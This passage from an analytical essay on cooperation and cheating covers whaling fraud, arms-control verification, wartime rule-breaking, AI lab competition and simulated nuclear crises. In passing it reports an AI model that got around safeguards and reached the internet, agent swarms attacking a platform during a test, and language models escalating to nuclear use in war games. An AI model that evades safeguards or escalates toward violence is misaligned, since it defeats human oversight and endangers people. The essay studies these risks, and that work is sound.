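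A third attempt failed between 1987 and 1989, even though the same two governments were accepting intrusive inspections of their missiles at the time. This is good evidence that the technology itself was a large part of the problem. Other motives can also play a role, since governments sometimes cite verification as a polite reason for rejecting a deal they don't want, and the side with better technology has less reason to want a deal.

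### Whales cut up at sea

The Soviet Union hid nearly 180,000 of the whales it caught, though a whale should be harder to hide than a bomb. In 1946, it and 14 other countries signed a convention to regulate whaling. The convention's commission set catch limits and protected some species, as well as young whales and nursing mothers. Each country reported its own catch.

In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, and reported four.

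Factory ships made cheating much easier to hide because their crews could process whales in remote oceans, far from anyone who might count the carcasses. Whaling stations on land are easier to watch, but some Japanese stations also falsified their records.

The Soviet government set high production targets, and whaling crews who met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. According to a secret report from the early 1960s, 60% of the whales in the Soviet Antarctic catch were illegal, and the fleets would lose all of these if international observers came aboard. Norway had first proposed observers in the mid-1950s, but Soviet delegates delayed the scheme for years. At one point they demanded a larger quota first, and at another they insisted that observers come only from communist countries. The scheme began in 1972.

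Other countries had plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was cheating. It ran four Antarctic fleets to catch a quota that two could easily have filled. Humpback numbers near Australia and New Zealand collapsed in the early 1960s, and whaling stations there had to close. Some whalers and scientists suspected the Soviets, but they didn't know the scale of the cheating, and the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Norway also feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement. The real q was therefore much lower than one would expect from the number of clues, because suspicion doesn't deter cheating if nobody will act on it.

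The false reports also misled countries that were trying to protect the whales. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. In response, the commission lowered the minimum legal length, hoping to shift hunting from males to the smaller females, which the fleets had already severely depleted.

Observers ended the large-scale cheating but not all of it. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches. Others could be tricked. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, hunters who had caught a forbidden whale radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer while the whale was cut up, which took about half an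 hour. Russian scientists revealed the full story only after the Cold War.

### What states could check about AI

AI software belongs in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which might be able to steal it. A trained model is also easy to hide, because it consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

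The computers that train the largest models are much easier to find. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a design from 2022, uses about 150 megawatts including cooling, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its buildings and power lines, but the images can't show what the chips are computing, and one site may serve businesses, scientists and the armed forces at once. War on the Rocks concludes that this kind of computing "sits uneasily between the cases" that are easier and harder to control.

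In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training data and settings. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched the developer's record.

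The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 were being used to break the rules, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is far more than the 11% that Bill needed at the starting point. But this calculation assumes that a cheat can't tamper with the chips and that inspectors know where all the chips are. Governments would have to track them from the few factories that make them, and chips sold before tracking began could already be at a secret site.

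Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), are cautiously optimistic about checking compliance with rules for sites with thousands of advanced chips. They find that states could eventually use six largely independent methods, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all of them. The monitoring devices could work like the sensor at the missile factory, confirming that a developer had kept a rule without revealing its model. Many of these tools still don't exist or haven't faced a determined attacker.

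Rivals could develop verification tools together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the risks of working together depend on the research area, and they identify verification as one of the more suitable areas. A state is also more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped design.

These methods work much better for large-scale training and use than for small-scale use. A drone that recognises targets can run its model on a single chip, and an army can adapt a finished model with far less computing power than training it took. Training also needs less computing power as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and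 2023. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 160 in four years. An agreement that is easy to verify when states sign it could therefore be much harder to verify a few years later.

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones and it is widely integrated into both military and civilian life. They suggest that states regulate how a technology is used instead of who has it. For example, states could agree not to attack each other's hospitals with AI, which wouldn't require anyone to inspect a model. But the victims would discover a violation only after an attack, and they would still need to find out who was responsible.

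### Knowing who did it

Noticing a defection and finding out who did it, which is called *attribution*, are separate problems. When Rose is Bill's only partner and he receives an empty parcel, he knows both that he was cheated and who did it. But a hospital whose computers stop working may have thousands of possible attackers. If it notices 90% of attacks but can trace only one in ten of those, q is 0.09, which is below the 0.11 needed even with the starting payoffs.

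Whaling had this problem too. In 1963, the whaling commission noted a sharp rise in humpback deaths that only large illegal catches could plausibly explain. Two years later, the biologist Graham Chittleborough hinted at the culprit without naming it. His evidence was two metal tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but that Soviet fleets reported finding in a sperm whale and a fin whale.

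Hackers can also plant false evidence. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. The code contained a hidden marker that matched software linked to North Korean hackers, but the security company Kaspersky found that the marker was forged. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

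A forgery like this can do more harm than an unsolved attack, because the victim may punish an innocent partner. Suppose a third person has a 2% chance each month of successfully framing Rose, and Bill then stops dealing with her for good. Their swaps would last 50 months on average even if neither ever cheated. Bill could protect Rose by demanding stronger evidence, but then he would catch fewer real cheats.

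AI could make it harder to work out who carried out a cyberattack by rewriting code to remove the attacker's habits or imitate somebody else's. A government could also admit that an attack came from its AI system but deny having ordered it. AI can also help investigators, especially when the attacker uses a model that runs on its developer's computers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic was able to study the hackers' activity on its own service, and it attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no record of that activity.

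## How much one defector can gain or destroy

Suppose a collector offers Rose a fortune for her red cap. She has a much stronger reason to keep it and take Bill's cap too. Or suppose a new kind of firework lets anyone in town burn down the post office. Rose is no more tempted to cheat than before, but the swaps are still in danger because only one person among thousands has to light the fuse, out of malice or by mistake.

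These two changes need different remedies, though people often treat them as one when they discuss dangerous technology. Bill can offset Rose's larger temptation to defect by watching her more closely or making their swaps worth more to her. Neither remedy will stop a stranger with a firework, because the stranger has no relationship with Bill to lose.

### The security dilemma

States can increase each other's temptation to defect without meaning to. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends partly on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It also depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether the same effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Jervis suggested measuring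 this balance by how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends.

Suppose two countries have weapons that work for both attack and defence. Neither wants to attack, and each wants only enough weapons to stop the other. The first has weapons worth $100 million. If stopping those weapons costs $50 million, the second country buys that much, and the first then needs only $25 million. Both can cut their forces safely. If stopping them costs $200 million, the second country buys that much, the first then needs $400 million, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money.

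When attackers have an advantage, a state gains more by arming while its rival doesn't (T rises), and the rival loses more (S falls). In a crisis, each side may also have a reason to strike first.

The balance between attack and defense is hard to judge in advance. In 1914, most European general staffs planned for quick offensives, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage for years. States act on their beliefs about this balance, so a mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can also start an arms race.

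### Submarines and merchant ships

Before the First World War, the rules of naval war let a warship stop and search an enemy merchant ship. The warship could sometimes sink it, but only after getting everyone on board to safety. A cruiser could follow these rules at little risk because it was faster and better armed than the ships it stopped.

A submarine that obeyed the rules had to give up its main advantage and surface, where a single shell could pierce its hull and prevent it from diving again. It had no room for prisoners and few sailors to spare to crew a captured ship. The German submarine U-17 still obeyed the rules in October 1914. It stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway and let the crew take to the lifeboats before sinking the ship. Britain then armed some merchant ships, told others to ram submarines, and sent out decoys with hidden guns. These were reasonable ways to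 protect shipping, but they made it much more dangerous for a submarine to warn a ship before attacking.

In May 1915, U-20 torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed nearly 1,200 people. Under pressure from the United States, Germany promised a year later to stop sinking merchant ships without warning, and it kept the promise for about nine months. In December 1916, the head of its naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917 and easily passed that target in April. But the United States entered the war the same month, Britain started to use convoys, and the losses fell. Germany had decided to break the rules based on an estimate that badly overstated what it would gain.

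After the war, governments restated the old rules for submarines. A 1936 protocol, which Germany also joined, required a submarine to get everyone aboard a merchant ship to safety before sinking it, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, despite orders to follow the rules, and killed more than 100 people. Britain again armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a submarine that gave a warning could now expect aircraft or destroyers as well as gunfire. Germany dropped its restrictions step by step. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

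Survivors and radio messages made many of the violations obvious, so better detection could hardly have saved these rules. Punishment was weak because the countries that might have imposed it were breaking the rules too. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they didn't base his sentence on this, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things.

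German surface raiders such as the *Emden* mostly followed the old rules during the First World War, which suggests that the submarine itself was much of the reason submarine crews broke them. Governments at war also had other reasons to sink ships that carried food and weapons to their enemies.

### Gas at Ypres

Someone facing a large temptation may also look for a way to cheat without breaking the wording of a rule. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, Germany and other countries agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine into the Allied lines. A cylinder isn't a projectile, so Germany could say it had kept to the declaration. This was a poor defence, since the Hague Regulations of 1907 banned poison.

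The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months later, and both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration clearly prohibited. Gas masks reduced what either side could gain. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle, when each could expect retaliation and little lasting advantage. Countries complied with the ban on gas more once they had less to gain by breaking it, but they broke the submarine rules again.

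### More parties able to do great harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Cities probably wouldn't last long, even if almost everybody wanted them to. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes and solving global problems together. He considers it an open question whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

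He distinguishes the easy bomb, which is a problem mainly because of the number of people who could use it, from technologies that give powerful states a strong reason to cause destruction, such as a weapon that lets whoever strikes first escape retaliation. The main problem with those technologies is the temptation to use them, which can arise with only two states.

If each of 10 parties has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 parties, it is about 99%. For the total risk to stay at 5% with 100 parties, each party's chance would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

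Parties act independently if knowing what one does doesn't help you predict what the others will do, and this is rarely quite true. Suppose nobody acts in a normal year, but one year in ten brings a crisis in which each party acts with probability 50%. Each party's overall chance of acting is still 5% a year, but the chance that at least one acts is now about 10% a year, whether there are 10 parties or 100. The disaster may be worse, though, because about 50 of the 100 parties would act in the same year.

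Doubt about the 5% figure matters for the same reason. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, which average to 5%. The chance that at least one of 100 parties acts then falls from 99% to about 55%, which is still alarming.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

A group can cause a disaster even if none of its members wants one. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether the action would do more good than harm. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate is likely to go ahead.

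Suppose ten laboratories each consider publishing a way to make a virus more infectious. Publication would have a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value honestly, but with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each laboratory then has a 16% chance of publishing. If their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten publishes. If they published only when a majority voted for it, the chance of publication would be about 0.2%.

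Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend that people in this position give weight to what others have decided, and sometimes hold back even when they think they should go ahead. This advice can be wrong when any party has a veto, because the most pessimistic of the ten could then block something useful.

The power to act alone can also help everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a single country could work out how to keep advanced AI under control and share the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing this information benefited the United States too, because a country is no safer when its rival loses control of a weapon.

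### Competition between AI developers

AI companies face both problems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition could produce a race to the bottom on safety. One company spends less on safety to move faster, and its rivals cut their own spending because they expect to fall behind. They can all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

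Close races make this worse. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months on extra safety tests and still finish first. With a two-month lead, the same tests would put it behind unless the rival also stops to test.

The paper assumes that finishing first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many industries it doesn't, because later companies can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. Drug companies also have good reasons to hurry, but regulation and lawsuits limit how careless they can be.

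Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. The factors correspond closely to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Factor | What it means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the others will probably cooperate | Less fear of being the only one |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more if all are careful | R rises |
| Low exposure | A company loses less if it is careful alone | S rises |
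| Low advantage | A company gains less if it is careless alone | T falls |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses more if all are careless | P falls |

If companies with the starting payoffs met only once, no amount of trust would make cooperating worthwhile. But if customers deserted the less careful company, so that T fell from 5 to 2, a company would do better by cooperating if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to cooperate.

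The shared downside became much more obvious in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

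There were also some reasons for more trust. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. These steps are more convincing than a joint statement because they require the companies to give something up.

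The agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump in late September is less convincing. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

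Advanced AI seems to increase both what a defector can gain and what those who cooperate can lose. In late November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that this is a substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its models got around safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

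Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to wait too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

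Rivals may also struggle to tell whether a delay is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one stage of training and planned to use the six-week delay for the next. If outsiders can't rule that out, the delay builds less trust, even if it was a real sacrifice.

The risk also grows with the number of developers, because any one of them could release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose that each of four labs has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one lab releases such a model. Labs use similar tests, so their mistakes are probably correlated. That would make 50% too high, but it would also mean that when one lab misses a danger, the others are more likely to miss it too. There are also many more than four developers. Rendall and colleagues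 cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### Whether China is racing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards AI far more capable than humans, and that American companies with an interest in the outcome have promoted much of the talk of a race. They warn that this talk could push China into racing. If they are right, this is a security dilemma, in which the United States' attempt to stay safe by staying ahead gives China a reason to catch up. However, their evidence is mostly about China's public statements and behaviour, and a government racing in secret might look much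 the same.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead isn't nearly that long, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about whether a lead of 6 to 12 months gives safety research enough time, which it might on Amodei's view but Lifland thinks is far too short.

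### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic originally promised in its safety policy to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026 but kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the five factors, Anthropic thinks being careful alone would leave it too exposed and would also be bad for everyone else.

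Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. For example, a RAND report found that nobody could yet meet a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

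Anthropic now promises to delay when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy was conditional too, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. But Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others didn't match them, whereas for future models it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do.

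If two players copy each other's last move and both make the same first move, they will repeat it forever, whether it was to cooperate or to defect. Similarly, if every AI developer waited for strong evidence that the others were careful before being careful itself, none might ever provide that evidence. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern exactly, since its policy says it would also consider pausing in other cases, and it delayed training in November.

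The change has also damaged trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still came to view the change more favourably than at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think the old promise gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. They also welcome its new public reports on risk, though Anthropic still largely judges its own performance.

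Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. This describes the problem well, but every competitor could truthfully say the same, and then nobody would pause. An enforceable rule that applied to all of them would remove that excuse. Amodei's call for legislation is consistent with this, although a rule that covered only American companies would leave them exposed to foreign competitors.

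### How far defenders can keep up

Very few people want to kill on a large scale, so a 5% chance for each party is far too high for most. But their rarity offers much less protection once many people have the ability. Suppose only one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. If 1,000 people can make such a weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1 in 10,000. If 100 million people can make it, somebody will almost certainly use it.

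The skill needed to make such weapons has also been a protection. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. AI could help people who have the motive but lack the skill. Anthropic's policy requires filters and access controls on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. These measures can keep the number of capable people small, provided other developers adopt them too.

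In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. They therefore question the common assumption that cheaper attacks always favour attackers. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. Attackers get in if they find a flaw that the defenders have missed.

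| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

As attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, the danger rises and then falls. An AI tool that helps everyone find flaws could therefore make software less safe for a few years and then safer than it was before. This depends on defenders keeping up, and on programmers not adding new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

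AI can already find and repair some software flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. An attacker only needs to find a flaw, while a defender also has to write a repair and get people to install it, and hospitals and factories often run old machines for years without updates. Biological defences can be slower still, because even a vaccine that scientists design in days takes months to test, make and distribute.

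## How fast the parties must act

Swapping caps more often should help Bill and Rose. If they swap every week instead of every month, the next swap is closer, so a δ of 0.9 per month becomes about 0.974 per week. With the starting payoffs, Bill then has to catch only about one cheat in 37 instead of one in nine, as long as each swap is as easy to check as before.

Acting faster often doesn't make cooperation easier, because partners learn less about each other's behaviour in a week than in a month. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: making partners more patient, letting them change their behaviour more often, and telling them the results sooner. If partners can see exactly what each other did, all three have the same effect. If they can't, patience still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder for partners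 who are already patient.

### What a silent week reveals

Suppose Bill and Rose run a cap stall together. Neither can watch the other work, but satisfied customers send letters. On average, five letters arrive every two months if both partners are careful, and one every two months if either cuts corners. The letters don't show who was careless, so the only punishment is to close the stall, which leaves both partners with P from then on. They agree to close it after any round without a letter.

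Careful partners will sometimes get no letters either. Let a be the chance per round that the stall closes when both are careful, and b the chance when one cuts corners. Cutting corners raises the risk of closure by b − a, but the stall is also worth less to begin with, because honest partners can lose it too. With the starting payoffs, the condition for cooperation becomes

**(b − 2a) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1**

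If a is 0, this is the original condition with b in place of q. Otherwise, silence has to be more than twice as likely when someone cuts corners as when no one does, or no amount of patience will help.

| Length of round | Chance of no letters if both are careful | Chance if one cuts corners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8% | 61% | 7.4 |
| Week | 54% | 88% | 1.6 |
| Day | 91% | 98% | 1.07 |

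The partners can cooperate if they act and review the letters monthly, but not if they do both weekly. If they acted weekly but judged four weeks together, a letter in the first week would tell both that the month could not pass without one, and either could then cut corners for the other three weeks. They can prevent this by keeping the letters in a locked box that they open once a month. With the box and δ at 0.9 per month, neither partner gains by cutting corners for even one week.

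Speed does this kind of damage when the evidence of cheating is a lack of good news or a figure that chance keeps moving up and down. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) that firms which see only a fluctuating market price can't sustain a cartel if they can adjust their output very often. Speed doesn't do this damage when the evidence is a distinct piece of bad news. If a complaint is ten times as likely when someone cuts corners, it is equally strong evidence whether it arrives after a day or a month. A government that finds a banned missile can therefore respond at once, while one that has heard nothing reassuring from a rival would do better to wait.

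### July 1914

Waiting is much harder when the other side might do something irreversible in the meantime. On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands over the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne. Twelve days later, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war.

Many generals in 1914 mistakenly believed that attackers had the advantage, so they feared that a delay of a day or two could lose the war. They had to call up reservists and send them to the border by rail, on timetables that staff officers had drawn up long before. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned ministers that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day's delay. Germany planned to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège almost immediately, so for Germany, mobilising was very close to attacking. Russian generals told the Tsar that mobilising against Austria alone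 would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day.

The telegraph also left less time to think. The historian David Paull Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* (2003) that it sped up diplomatic crises. He contrasts these with slower crises such as the Trent affair of 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. The transatlantic cable had failed, so the news took almost three weeks to reach London. Tempers had time to cool, and the United States released the envoys. But slow news can be dangerous too. In 1812, the United States declared war on Britain without knowing that, two days earlier, Britain had announced it would suspend trade restrictions that were among the main American grievances.

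A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate whether military plans really overwhelmed diplomacy. Trachtenberg doubts that they did, partly because governments gave so little thought to what terms might settle the dispute. He also argues that leaders knew mobilisation was dangerous and that the danger was part of the bargaining, since fear of war could make the other side compromise. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, which makes the exact order of mobilisations a distraction. The two disagree about how much to blame Germany, but both think leaders' choices mattered more than railway timetables.

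The early part of the crisis supports them. Austria waited 25 days after the murder before it sent its demands, so governments had time to negotiate, but Austria and Germany used it to prepare for a war with Serbia. Haste probably mattered more in the final week. The Kaiser first read Serbia's conciliatory reply on 28 July, nearly three days after Serbia delivered it, and wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day. More time that week would have given mediators a better chance, but only with governments that wanted a settlement.

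### The flash crash

Automated traders can get into trouble before people have time to contact one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when a mutual fund started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the level of the market. According to the official report by two American regulators, the program set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price.

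High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This extra trading made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The futures exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover when it resumed. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent.

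The crash was mostly a failure of coordination rather than cheating. All traders benefit from a market where somebody will buy when prices fall, but in a panic each firm is safer if it gets out first. There was also some cheating. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, though experts disagree about how much this contributed.

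Regulators responded with *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading after a sudden price change. The first version paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems that adapt to one another can also form dangerous feedback loops. They note that groups of AI agents already trade valuable assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, where the worst mistakes can't be cancelled afterwards the way trades can.

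### Language models in simulated crises

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War partly because they could talk directly and had hours to make decisions. AI could shorten that time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this promise means much less if a leader has five minutes to approve a recommendation from an AI system that has been analysing the crisis all day.

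In an early test of how language models behave in simulated crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five tended to escalate at first, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but later ones have also escalated.

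In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored a nuclear warning at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude's was about 850 in both.

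This is weaker evidence that time pressure is dangerous than it looks. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen move more extreme. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time to think, which created the familiar problem of a known last round. A model that was losing near the end had as long to reason as before, but it had no later turns in which to recover or face the consequences of its moves.

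In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested that problem more directly with 320 games between copies of a language model. In each round the players chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would last ten rounds, every game ended in an attack.

When the players could send each other messages, only 42.5% of games ended in an attack. Almost all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first round, before either player had read anything from the other. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from expecting to talk or from the different instructions, rather than from the messages themselves.

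Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, rather than having them play long games, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, so the results seem to depend heavily on whether a model is giving one piece of advice or trying to beat a rival.

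The models in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who had to act on the first answer would not have time to discover this inconsistency by repeating the question.

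The crisis itself, rather than the model, may also cause escalation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and groups of students the same four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and reducing risk, so their explanations would have been a poor warning of escalation.

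These experiments are useful evidence about what models recommend in a crisis, but only weak evidence about the effects of speed, because none of them gave a model, or a person supervising one, too little time to check an answer.

### Rules that take years to make

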